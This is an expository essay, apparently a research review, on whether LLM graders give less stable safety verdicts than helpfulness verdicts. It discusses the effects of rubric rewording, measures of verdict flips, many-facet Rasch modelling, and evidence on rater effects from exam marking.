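# Why safety judgments may be more fragile than helpfulness judgments in model graders

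## Model graders, rubrics and what counts as a stable judgment

A model grader, also called an LLM (large language model) judge, is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually those of other language models, according to a written rubric. The rubric sets out which qualities, or dimensions, to judge, such as helpfulness and safety, and what separates one score from the next. Developers use model graders because they need to judge many thousands of open-ended answers, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for people to grade.

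Some evidence suggests that model graders judge safety less consistently than helpfulness. Harm may be harder to judge consistently, or safety may only look worse because of how people have measured it. Telling these explanations apart requires a precise definition of a stable judgment.

### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache, and the chatbot answers, "One or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, and no more than eight in a day." The grader receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and returns a score. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, this answer probably earns a 4, or a 3 if the grader marks it down for brevity. For safety, the rubric might require only a yes or no judgment on whether the answer complies with the policy on medical advice. The answer passes if the policy allows ordinary dosing information,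 but fails if the policy requires a warning for people with liver disease.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used those formats in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They had a model grade OpenAI's chatbots with a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a four-point helpfulness scale, and averaged helpfulness only over the answers graded safe. The difference in format affects any comparison between the two dimensions. A change from 4 to 3 on helpfulness leaves the answer near the top of the scale, while any change on safety crosses the whole scale. However, a four-point scale has three boundaries where a score can change, and a yes/no verdict has only one. A raw count of changed verdicts is therefore not a fair comparison, and it isn't obvious which dimension it makes look more stable. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria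 and Harm Categories*, avoided the problem by asking for yes/no verdicts on the same answers for six criteria, including safety and helpfulness.

A grader can also choose between two answers instead of scoring one, but its choice can suggest a clearer difference in quality than the evidence supports. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each, shuffling the order in which the answers appeared. On average, 13.6% of the runs for a pair went against that pair's majority verdict. The graders picked winners even though, when they scored each answer separately, the average gap within a pair was under 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features of an answer sway choices between two answers more easily than they sway absolute scores.

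The less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited a well-known set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. Of the answers that people had preferred as less harmful, the auditors judged 43.7% to be harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a usable answer. Comparing two answers therefore measures something different from a yes/no safety verdict, even if both are called harmlessness.

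### Where the verdicts go

Model graders are used most visibly in benchmarks. A safety benchmark such as HarmBench sends a model several hundred harmful requests, a grader labels each reply as harmful or not, and the main score is the share of replies labeled harmful. Benchmarks of general quality sometimes include safety too. For example, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto with a rubric that covers correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

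In training, a model learns from the scores that graders give its answers. Yuan and colleagues describe a scheme in which the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score times its safety score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the paracetamol answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.9 with a safety score of 1, 0.45 with a safety score of 0.5, and 0 with a safety score of 0. An unstable safety judgment can therefore reduce the reward for an otherwise excellent answer to zero.

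Developers also publish safety verdicts from model graders when they release a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported how often "LLM-based grading models" found no unsafe output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar rate of safe completions, but warns that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. A higher rate than in the previous card may reflect a better model, a looser policy or a new grader that flags fewer outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) argues more generally that when a score changes after someone replaces the grader, accuracy figures alone cannot identify the cause.

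### Two opposite ways to fail

A stable grader keeps its verdicts when a rule is only reworded and changes them when the policy changes enough to require different ones. Suppose a rule says that an answer on dosing "must not" omit a warning about liver disease. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" (and adjusting the grammar) is a rewording that leaves the standard the same, so every verdict should stay the same. Replacing it with "should avoid" is a policy change that makes the rule laxer, so some verdicts should change. Part of the difficulty is that the two edits look equally small on the page.

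Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested for both failures. Their graders decided whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had acted safely under a written policy. The researchers reworded policies by changing the sentence structure, swapping synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold for risk. To test a real change in policy, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. They ran both tests because either one alone is easy to pass. For example, a grader whose verdicts did not depend on the policy would do perfectly on the rewordings.

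Switching from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts across five graders, and all but one of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The rewordings flipped far fewer verdicts, at most about 10 percentage points more than flipped with no change at all. Weng and colleagues conclude that graders respond to meaningful and meaningless edits "with comparable strength". That is hard to accept for the switch from strict to lenient, which flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording did for the same grader. The claim holds up better for small policy edits. In four of the five graders, moving the exceptions around flipped more verdicts than softening "must not" to "should avoid".

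Both failures also occur outside safety. In the grading of text quality, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that reordering or paraphrasing a rubric shifted the scores, especially with methods that rely most directly on the rubric's raw text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that verdicts often stayed the same when they should have changed. They took criteria that clinicians had written for judging medical answers and had a model reverse each criterion's meaning, so that a pass should have become a fail. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The grader was a small model from 2024, and some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, so the figures are weak evidence about current graders. They still show that a verdict can be stable for a bad reason. Safety graders can also fail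 to respond to changed criteria. When Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) changed the definition of safety in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, about 5% of verdicts changed where more than 15% should have.

### What instability is not

Stability and accuracy are different properties of a grader. A grader that called every answer safe would be perfectly stable under rewording but useless. If two wordings of the same standard produce opposite verdicts on the same answer, at least one verdict must be wrong, assuming the standard settles the case, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found large differences between wordings and concluded only that safety benchmarks are under-specified. Showing that they are inaccurate would require human labels or some other reference.

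Nor is it the same as randomness between runs. A grader can return different verdicts on identical input, even with its temperature, the setting that controls random variation in its output, at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four graders ten times over on benchmarks of general quality and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the grader. Any test of rewording has to subtract this noise. Weng and colleagues did so by rerunning the unaltered prompt three times:

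excess flips = flips after rewording − flips between identical runs

Correcting for flips between identical runs can change the conclusion. With GPT-5.4-mini, each type of rewording flipped roughly 6% to 10% of verdicts, but identical runs flipped 6.8%. Averaged over the rewordings, the excess was 1.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Sensitivity to the style of an answer is a separate problem from sensitivity to the wording of the rubric, because the rubric stays fixed while the answer changes. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that surface features, especially apologetic language, could flip up to 98% of a grader's safety preferences. This is a serious fault in how the grader reads answers, and a better-worded rubric may not fix it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also changed the answers, by translating and paraphrasing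 them, and left the rubric alone. Their results bear on whether safety verdicts survive a change in how the answer is expressed, but are only indirect evidence about the effect of rewording the rubric.

### Three measures of instability

Researchers measure instability in at least three ways: the change in the overall rate of unsafe verdicts, the share of individual verdicts that flip, and the change in the ranking of the models under test. These measures can give different results. Here are invented verdicts on ten answers, five from model X and five from model Y, under two wordings of the same safety rubric.

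| Answer | Model | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | unsafe | safe |
| 2 | X | unsafe | unsafe |
| 3 | X | safe | safe |
| 4 | X | safe | safe |
| 5 | X | safe | safe |
| 6 | Y | unsafe | safe |
| 7 | Y | safe | unsafe |
| 8 | Y | safe | unsafe |
| 9 | Y | safe | safe |
| 10 | Y | safe | safe |

Each wording yields three unsafe verdicts in ten, but the verdicts on four answers (1, 6, 7 and 8) differ between the wordings. A report that gave only the overall rate, 30% both times, would miss these changes and show perfect stability. The ranking also reverses, because model Y has one unsafe answer against the other model's two under wording A, which makes it look safer, and two against one under wording B.

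The arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the number of verdicts that go from safe to unsafe, *b* the number that go from unsafe to safe, and *n* the total. Then:

change in rate = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

share of flips = (*a* + *b*) / *n*

In the table, *a* and *b* are both 2, so the flips cancel in the rate but add up in the share. The share of flips can therefore never be smaller than the change in the rate, so a minimum number of flips can be calculated from published rates. Zhang used one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge six models' replies to the 400 HarmBench requests under twelve prompts that shared a definition of harm. The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, so at least about 24% of the verdicts on that model must have flipped between the two extreme prompts. Some of the prompts differed in more than wording, since half of them told the grader to break each reply into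 separate claims. But even among prompts with the same structure and framing, the rate for DeepSeek V3 moved by up to 20.1 points.

Model rankings are often more stable than the individual verdicts they are based on. A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Zhang's prompts gave an average tau of 0.89, so, ignoring ties, two prompts disagreed on about one pair in eighteen. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every prompt, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores were closer, swapped places depending on the prompt. Ayyagari's main grader flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on one benchmark between identical runs, but the flips mostly averaged out and the set of top-ranked models never changed.

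A stable ranking is thus weak evidence that individual verdicts are stable. Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard Auto's method of turning verdicts into a ranking produced near-perfect stability. Yet the graders' scores on the rubric's five criteria left between a quarter and nine-tenths of the variation in their overall verdicts unexplained. Flipped verdicts that cancel out matter little for a leaderboard, but they matter much more in a training run that rewards answers one at a time. Many studies also report chance-corrected agreement, which discounts the matches expected by chance given how often the graders use each label.

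### The question

Safety counts here as intrinsically more fragile than helpfulness if rewording the rubric changes a grader's safety verdicts more than its helpfulness verdicts, even when four things are equal between the two dimensions: the base rate (the share of answers that truly fail), the mix of clear and borderline answers, the format of the scale, and the quality of the rubric. If the difference disappears under these conditions, safety only looked more fragile. The rival explanations are that harm is rare among the answers people grade, that safety rubrics use vaguer wording, that people themselves disagree about what is harmful, and that training has already given the grader a standard of harm that competes with the written one.

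## The many-facet Rasch model and how it would reveal a fragile dimension

Counting flipped verdicts is a poor way to find out whether rewording disturbs safety more than helpfulness, because the count also depends on how good the answers are, how strict the grader is and how demanding each dimension is. Exam boards have a similar problem, because a candidate's mark depends partly on which examiner reads the essay. The many-facet Rasch model separates these influences. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the answer, the dimension or the grader. The model extends one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for test questions with right and wrong answers. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes for designers of language exams, explains the many-facet version in full.

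### From one verdict to an equation

Take a single yes/no verdict and let *P* be the probability of a pass, meaning "safe" for safety and "helpful" for helpfulness. The odds of a pass are *P* / (1 − *P*), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds expresses the same thing in logits. Even odds are 0 logits, odds of 4 to 1 are about 1.4, and odds of 1 to 4 are about −1.4. In the Rasch model, the log-odds are a simple sum:

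ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *Q* − *D* − *S*

*Q* is the quality of the answer, *D* is the difficulty of passing on this dimension, and *S* is the severity of the grader. If *Q* is 2 and *D* and *S* are both 0.5, the log-odds of a pass are 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is a 73% chance. A grader one logit more severe would cut that to 50%. Only the differences between these numbers matter, so analysts usually set the average difficulty and the average severity to zero.

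A computer program estimates the values from a large table of verdicts. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the best estimates make the predicted total scores match the observed ones. A grader that passes few answers therefore gets a high severity only if other graders passed more of the same answers.

One extra logit multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.72. Wright (1993) points out in *Logits?* that this holds anywhere on the scale when the data fit the model.

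A scale with more than two scores needs more than one bar. A four-point helpfulness scale has three, and the model compares each score with the one just below it:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *Q* − *D* − *S* − *T*ₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability of score *k*, and the threshold *T*ₖ is the difficulty of the step up to that score. Suppose the three thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, and *Q* − *D* − *S* is 1. The grader gives a 3 in 57% of cases, a 2 in 21%, a 4 in 21%, and a 1 in 1%. If *Q* − *D* − *S* falls by one logit, scores of 2 and 3 become equally likely, and the average score drops from 3.0 to 2.5.

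The simplest version uses the same thresholds for every dimension. The partial credit model gives each dimension its own thresholds, which makes sense if a 3 on helpfulness and a 3 on safety mean different things, but it needs more data. A rule of thumb in the Council of Europe chapter is at least ten observations of each score. If one answer in twenty is unsafe, it takes about 200 verdicts to collect ten unsafe ones.

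### Adding the wording of the rubric

Rubric wording can enter the equation as another facet. Winsteps gives a version for exams with several tasks, which subtracts a term for how challenging each task is. Putting the wording in place of the task, and returning to yes/no verdicts, gives:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *Q* − *D* − *S* − *W*

*W* is how much harder a pass becomes under a particular wording. In this version a wording has the same effect on every dimension. If safety is more fragile than helpfulness, that is false, and the equation needs one more term:

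ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *Q* − *D* − *S* − *W* − *X*

*X* is an interaction, an extra shift for one combination of wording and dimension. In statistical terms, the claim that safety judgments are more fragile is a claim about this interaction.

Suppose a rewording makes both dimensions 0.2 logits harder to pass and safety a further 0.8. *W* is then 0.2, and *X* is 0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Here is what happens to an answer that starts at 0 logits on both dimensions and to one that starts at 3:

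| Answer | Old wording | New wording, helpfulness | New wording, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 50% | 45% | 27% |
| Clear pass | 95% | 94% | 88% |

The interaction is 0.8 logits in both rows, but it produces a gap of 18 percentage points for the borderline answer and only 6 for the clear pass.

To judge whether an estimated interaction is more than noise, analysts divide it by its standard error and treat a result above 2 or below −2 as a sign of a real effect. *Many Facets and Hierarchical Model Testing* (Adams and Wu, 2010) describes another test, which fits the model with and without the interaction and compares the deviance, a measure of poor fit. Both tests give weaker evidence when analysts search for interactions instead of testing one they predicted. Ten wordings and six dimensions make 60 combinations, and about three of them would pass the first test by chance.

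*A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted an equation of nearly this form. Two experts judged 249 replies from an AI programming tutor on five yes/no criteria. The equation gave each criterion its own shift for questions in which the student had supplied enough information. The estimated shifts ranged from 0.17 logits for providing guidance to 0.67 for the correctness of the next steps. Their uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily and all included zero, so these differences don't establish an interaction. Only 5% of the questions lacked information, which left few replies for comparison. A study of wording can avoid this problem by collecting the same number of verdicts under each wording.

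### Why the quality of the answers drops out

With one grader and two wordings, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let *a* again count the flips in one direction, here from pass to fail, and *b* those from fail to pass. For any one answer, the chance of the first kind of flip divided by the chance of the second is:

[*P*₁ × (1 − *P*₂)] / [(1 − *P*₁) × *P*₂]

This is the odds of a pass under the old wording divided by the odds under the new one. Both contain the same *Q*, *D* and *S*, which cancel, so only the shift due to the wording remains. The estimate for a whole set of answers is therefore:

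shift in logits = ln(*a* / *b*)

Suppose a rewording flips 40 safety verdicts, 30 of them from pass to fail, and 100 helpfulness verdicts, 60 of them from pass to fail. The shift is ln(30/10), or 1.1 logits, for safety and ln(60/40), or 0.4 logits, for helpfulness. Helpfulness has more than twice as many flips but a smaller shift, because most of its flips cancel out.

The cancellation is also a weakness. In the previous section's invented table of ten answers, four judgments flip, but the estimated shift is ln(1), or zero. A rewording can make the grader stricter overall, or it can change which answers the grader flags. *W* and *X* measure only the first effect. Detecting the second requires either the fit statistics described below or another interaction term between the wording and the individual answer.

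Another problem is that the interaction depends on the direction of the shifts as well as their size. If a rewording makes helpfulness 0.5 logits harder to pass and safety 0.5 logits easier, the interaction is 1 logit, even though both dimensions have moved equally far. Fragility is about the size of the shifts, so it is more useful to compare how widely each dimension's shifts vary over several rewordings. Four rewordings might shift safety by 1.0, −0.8, 0.6 and −0.8 logits, and helpfulness by 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. Both sets average zero, but the average size of a shift, ignoring its sign, is 0.8 logits for safety and 0.15 for helpfulness.

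Noise also makes the estimated shifts vary, and by different amounts for the two dimensions. With 400 similar answers, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.10 logits if half of them pass and 0.23 if 95% do. So if most answers are safe, the safety estimates will vary more even when rewording has no effect on either dimension. When the Council of Europe chapter measures how much examiners differ in severity, it corrects for this noise by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. The same correction would work for wordings.

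### Logits and percentages

A shift of 0.5 logits moves a rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 5% only to 8%. For a small shift, the change in the rate is approximately:

change in rate ≈ shift in logits × *P* × (1 − *P*)

The same small shift in logits moves a rate of 50% about five times as far as a rate of 5%, because *P* × (1 − *P*) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%.

This can make either dimension look fragile. Suppose answers have a 50% chance of passing on helpfulness and a 95% chance on safety, and a rewording makes both dimensions 0.5 logits harder to pass. The pass rate falls by 12 points for helpfulness and 3 for safety, which makes helpfulness look four times as fragile. But the share of answers that fail on safety rises from 5% to 8%, a 60% increase, while the share that fail on helpfulness rises by only about a quarter. Someone who reported these relative increases would conclude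 that safety was more fragile, even though both dimensions shifted by the same amount in logits.

The reversal also appears in Shin and colleagues' estimates. They converted a shift of 0.24 logits for identifying the student's mistake into 3.7 percentage points, from a starting rate of 19%. The smaller shift of 0.17 logits for providing guidance came to 4.1 points, because that criterion started at 50%.

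Converting overall rates into logits doesn't fully solve the problem, because a set of answers is usually a mixture. If half the answers are clear passes at 3 logits and half are clear fails at −3, the overall pass rate is 50%. A rewording that makes every answer one logit harder to pass lowers that rate only to 45%, which looks like a shift of 0.2 logits, because hardly any answers were near the pass threshold. Zhang found harmful rates for DeepSeek V3 ranging from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of about 1.4 logits. If the replies were a mixture of clear and borderline cases, the shift for a typical reply was probably larger. Measuring it properly requires the verdicts on individual replies, which published rates don't provide.

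The model cannot estimate a finite quality for answers that every grader passes under every wording, and these answers contribute nothing to the estimated shifts. If most answers in a set are plainly safe, the conclusion about safety may depend on a few dozen borderline answers, even in a study with thousands of verdicts.

### What a fair comparison needs

In the cleanest design, called fully crossed, every grader judges every answer on both dimensions under every wording. Exam boards can rarely afford this with human examiners, but it is fairly cheap with model graders: 400 answers, four graders, two dimensions and five wordings take 16,000 verdicts. The Council of Europe chapter shows that a sparser design can also work, as long as shared answers connect all the raters. Without those connections, severity can't be separated from answer quality. For example, if graders use a different wording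 for each benchmark, a lower pass rate on one could mean a stricter wording or worse answers.

Zhang's verdicts concern only harm, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept the rubric fixed, so neither set of verdicts can be used to estimate the interaction between wording and dimension.

The safety and helpfulness rubrics are different texts, so they can't be reworded identically, but researchers can apply the same type of edit to both, such as the synonym swaps that Weng and colleagues used. Each rubric also needs several rewordings, because with only one, researchers couldn't tell an unlucky synonym in the safety rubric from a general weakness of safety judgments.

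Even then, a logit of safety may not equal a logit of helpfulness. *The Length of a Logit* (Linacre and Wright, 1989) compares a logit to an inch, which has a fixed length but means something different on a molehill and on a mountain. A logit always stands for the same proportional change in odds, but how much of the underlying property it covers depends on the raters and the scale. If raters distinguish levels of performance more sharply, the same two levels end up more logits apart. Merging the top two scores of a three-point scale also changes the measures, which is a good reason to use the same scale for both dimensions, whether yes/no or graded.

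Sharp distinctions make verdicts very consistent, which can produce extreme estimates that depend on a handful of exceptions. Only one of the 516 flips between Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies went the wrong way, so the formula above gives ln(515), or 6.2 logits, pooled over the graders. A second such flip would have lowered the estimate to about 5.5.

The usual remedy is to divide each shift by the standard deviation of the answers' quality on that dimension. Suppose a rewording shifts safety by 1.0 logit and helpfulness by 0.4, and the standard deviation is 4 logits on safety and 1 on helpfulness. Safety then moved by 0.25 standard deviations and helpfulness by 0.40, so helpfulness shifted more. Linacre and Wright use a similar ratio of standard deviations to put two tests of the same property into a common unit. Linking two tests normally also means aligning their starting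 points, for instance by matching a shared item, as Sachdeva and Boudol did in *Rating the Raters* (2026) for human and model ratings of hate speech. Comparing shifts doesn't require this alignment, because the starting point cancels out in the subtraction.

But safety and helpfulness are different properties, so dividing by the spread is only a convention for comparing them. The result also depends on which answers the researchers chose. If nearly all the answers are about equally safe, the spread on safety will be small, and dividing by it will make safety look fragile. Alternatively, experts could choose benchmark answers for each dimension, such as a clear pass and a borderline case, and researchers could express each shift as a fraction of the distance between them. This relies instead on the experts' judgment about which cases are comparable. It seems sensible to report the shifts both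 in logits and relative to the spread, and to be wary of any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

### One quality or two

The equations so far give each answer a single quality, *Q*, that counts toward both dimensions. This single-construct assumption fits safety and helpfulness badly. Clear instructions for making a poison may be very helpful to the person who asked but are unsafe, while a flat refusal is safe but no help at all. With a single *Q*, both answers would get a middling value, and the model would treat the difference between each answer's safety and helpfulness scores as noise.

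Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, show how much the model can leave unexplained when all dimensions share one quality. They had 17 open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. They then fitted the model with one quality per summary and measured how far the ratings were from its predictions. The gap exceeded the overall median for 75% of the summaries on consistency, but for only 35% on coherence. In a separate analysis of human ratings, the figures were 51% for consistency and 57% for coherence.

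So the predictions can be much worse for one dimension than for another, but that doesn't establish that the graders were unstable on consistency. Cong and colleagues caution that the gaps may come from disagreement between raters, faults in the model, or structure that the model leaves out. A dimension that has little to do with the shared quality will produce large gaps even if every grader applies it the same way every time. They also used a single prompt, so their results don't show how rewording it would affect the scores.

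It is better to give each answer two qualities, one for safety and one for helpfulness, using either a multidimensional model or two separate analyses. The shift for each dimension is still easy to estimate, because each answer is compared with itself under another wording. The two dimensions then no longer share a scale, so comparing their shifts depends on the rescaling just described. A single scale would make the comparison look exact, but it would assume that safe answers tend to be helpful ones.

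### Checking the fit

Two statistics, infit and outfit, show how well the verdicts fit the model's predictions. Both use the squared difference between each yes/no verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and the predicted probability of a pass, *P*, divided by *P* × (1 − *P*), the variance the model expects. Outfit is the plain average of these values, and infit is a weighted average that gives borderline answers more influence. Both should be close to 1. Higher values mean that the verdicts are more erratic than predicted, and lower values that they are more regular than predicted. According to the Council of Europe chapter, some researchers accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, while others prefer about 0.7 to 1.3.

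Suppose a grader judges 19 answers with a 50% chance of passing and one with a 99% chance, and fails the last one. That verdict contributes a value of 99, while the others contribute 1 each. Outfit is then 5.9, but infit is only 1.2. Outfit is good at detecting a rare, surprising verdict, such as a safety grader failing a harmless recipe because it mentions a knife, while infit is better at detecting many smaller inconsistencies. If a rewording doesn't change the average severity but changes which answers the grader fails, infit for safety should rise under the new wording.

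Repeated runs of identical prompts show how much of this is ordinary noise, but they need careful handling because the Rasch model treats each rating as separate evidence. Winsteps describes raters as independent experts, each with their own severity. Ten runs of one grader are more like one expert giving the same opinion ten times. Counting them as ten experts would make the standard errors far too small.

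Overall fit can be good even when safety verdicts are erratic, for example if nine in ten verdicts concern other dimensions. Infit and outfit should therefore be calculated separately for each combination of dimension and wording.

### Two alternatives

Generalizability theory divides the variance of the scores among the answers, the graders, the wordings and their combinations. It suits the question of fragility well in one respect, because it measures how much the effects of wordings vary instead of estimating them one at a time. It can also predict how much more dependable a score would become if developers averaged it over, say, five wordings. Winsteps associates it with exams whose organizers want raters to behave like "scoring machines" and mainly need to know that the raters' random variation is small. Developers want something similar from model graders.

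However, its usual form works with raw scores, so it has the same problem as percentages. A shift of 0.5 logits moves a 50% rate by about 12 points and a 5% rate by about 3. Because variance squares these differences, the same shift has about 17 times as large an effect at 50% as at 5%. A logistic model with random wording effects and a separate variance for each dimension would combine the advantages of both approaches.

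Other item response models, the wider family to which the Rasch model belongs, let discrimination vary. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of a pass rises with quality:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *A* × (*Q* − *D* − *S* − *W*)

The Rasch model in effect sets *A* to 1 everywhere. Suppose *A* is really 2 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and a rewording raises the bar by 0.5 on both. The log-odds then fall by 1.0 on safety and by 0.5 on helpfulness. A Rasch analysis would show an interaction of 0.5, which would make safety look more fragile even though the bar moved equally far on both relative to the differences between answers.

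When *A* varies, which dimension is harder to pass can depend on the quality of the answer, and the number of passes no longer contains all the information about that quality. The Council of Europe chapter objects that such models lose the Rasch model's invariance, the property that comparisons between answers don't depend on which raters or items the analyst used. This loss is serious for an exam board, which must give candidates comparable marks, but it matters less here, where the aim is to learn whether an apparent difference between two dimensions is real. If an interaction disappears once discrimination can vary, it is weak evidence of fragility.

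### What an interaction leaves unexplained

The main objection to this approach is that it describes an interaction without explaining it. An extra shift of 0.8 logits on safety could occur because the rewording accidentally changed the standard, because the safety rubric was already vague, or because the grader was relying on its own concept of harm. Adding terms to the model can narrow down where the effect occurs. If the same rewordings produce a large interaction in one developer's graders and none in another's, the text of the rubric cannot be the whole explanation. But the graders differ in many ways, and the model cannot determine which difference matters.

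The model can measure the interaction but can't explain it, so finding the cause takes an experiment that changes one suspected cause at a time. For example, researchers could replace the vague terms in a safety rubric with explicit rules, reword both versions in the same ways, and see whether the interaction shrinks. With a single grader and two wordings, ln(*a* / *b*) gives the shift directly. The full model becomes worthwhile when there are several graders, graded scales or missing verdicts.

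## What exam marking has learned about raters and criteria

Exam researchers have spent decades measuring how examiners differ, both overall and on particular criteria. Their results can show how common and how large interactions between rater and criterion are, and whether some criteria are harder to mark consistently than others. This evidence bears on safety only indirectly, because exam studies usually compare examiners using the same criteria, while a test of fragility rewords the criteria for a single grader. Still, if a phrase in a marking scheme is loose enough for two examiners to read it differently, paraphrasing it may well change how a single grader reads it.

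### Rater effects

A rater effect is a pattern in scores that comes from the rater rather than the work. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, catalogued the effects researchers had studied over the previous 75 years. Their two-part review explains how to use Rasch analysis to look for five of them: severity, central tendency, halo, randomness and differential severity.

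A severe examiner marks everyone down, for example by giving 2s and 3s on a four-point scale to essays that colleagues give 3s and 4s. This is the easiest effect to deal with. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a page in Mike Linacre's manual for his Rasch program Facets, the Rasch model adjusts for each rater's severity automatically.

An examiner with a central tendency avoids the highest and lowest scores, so on a four-point scale a very poor essay gets a 2 and an excellent one a 3. The average score can still look normal. Linacre's remedy is to estimate separate thresholds for each rater, which shows who overuses the middle scores. Central tendency can distort four-point helpfulness scores but not a yes/no safety verdict, which has no middle score.

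Halo means that an impression of one quality affects the scores for others, as when an examiner annoyed by bad spelling also marks down the argument. Jansen and colleagues varied the spelling quality in four essays by learners of English and asked 51 trainee teachers to mark them. Spelling errors lowered the scores for almost every other feature of the text. In a second study, trainees who had been warned about the effect showed less of it.

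Drift is a change over time in how an examiner marks, such as marking more harshly on Friday than on Monday. It can be hard to detect. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, found that a Rasch analysis detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when the effects were very large.

Random raters are inconsistent without any pattern, which raises their infit and outfit. Differential severity is systematic, as when an examiner is average overall but strict on grammar and lenient on argument. This is the interaction from the previous section, with the examiner in place of the wording, and it is the effect that matters most here.

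### Are some criteria harder to mark consistently?

*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analyzes one sitting of TestDaF, a German-language exam for foreigners applying to German universities. In that sitting, 29 trained examiners marked the essays of 1,359 candidates, with two examiners for each essay. They gave separate scores, on a four-point scale, for global impression, treatment of the task and linguistic realization.

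The examiners still differed in severity after training. The most severe was 4.26 logits above the most lenient, about a third of the range among the candidates. Adjusting for severity would have changed the level awarded to 13.5% of candidates.

The examiners also differed in how they treated the criteria. Of the 87 pairings of an examiner with a criterion, 37.9% had scores at least two standard errors from the model's prediction, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For pairings of an examiner with a candidate, the figure was 3.6%. Eckes concluded that examiners were much less consistent across criteria than across candidates.

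That comparison is weaker than it looks, because each examiner gave about 94 scores on each criterion but only about three to each candidate. The standard errors for candidates were therefore around five times as large, and a real interaction between examiner and candidate could easily have gone unnoticed. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a standard deviation of a little under half a logit for the interactions between examiner and criterion, compared with about one logit for overall severity. The interaction between examiner and criterion is therefore real and fairly large, but examiners differ more in overall severity.

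A high rate of interactions doesn't show which criterion is causing them. Here are invented severities, in logits, for three examiners on two criteria:

| Examiner | Grammar | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The examiners' severities are spread five times as widely on coherence as on grammar, so coherence is the less stable criterion. An interaction analysis doesn't show this, because it compares each examiner with their own average. Examiner A is 0.4 logits stricter than their own average on grammar and 0.4 more lenient on coherence, and Examiner C is the reverse, so the interactions are equally large for both criteria. Identifying the less stable criterion requires comparing the spread of severities on each one. The same is true of safety and helpfulness under different wordings.

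Eckes reports an infit of 1.12 for treatment of the task, 0.94 for linguistic realization and 0.93 for global impression. Scores for treatment of the task were slightly more erratic than the model predicted, but all three values are well within the usual limits, so the trained examiners apparently did not mark any criterion very erratically.

A 1999 meta-analysis by Hoyt and Kerns, which Eckes summarizes, covered 79 generalizability studies of many kinds of rating. On average, raters' overall severity and their reactions to particular people accounted for 37% of the variance in scores. For attributes that raters had to infer, such as overall achievement or a personality trait, the share was 49%. This difference is the best reason in the exam literature to expect some dimensions to be less stable than others. It doesn't obviously apply more to safety than to helpfulness, though, because a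 grader has to infer both whether an answer could cause harm and whether it would help.

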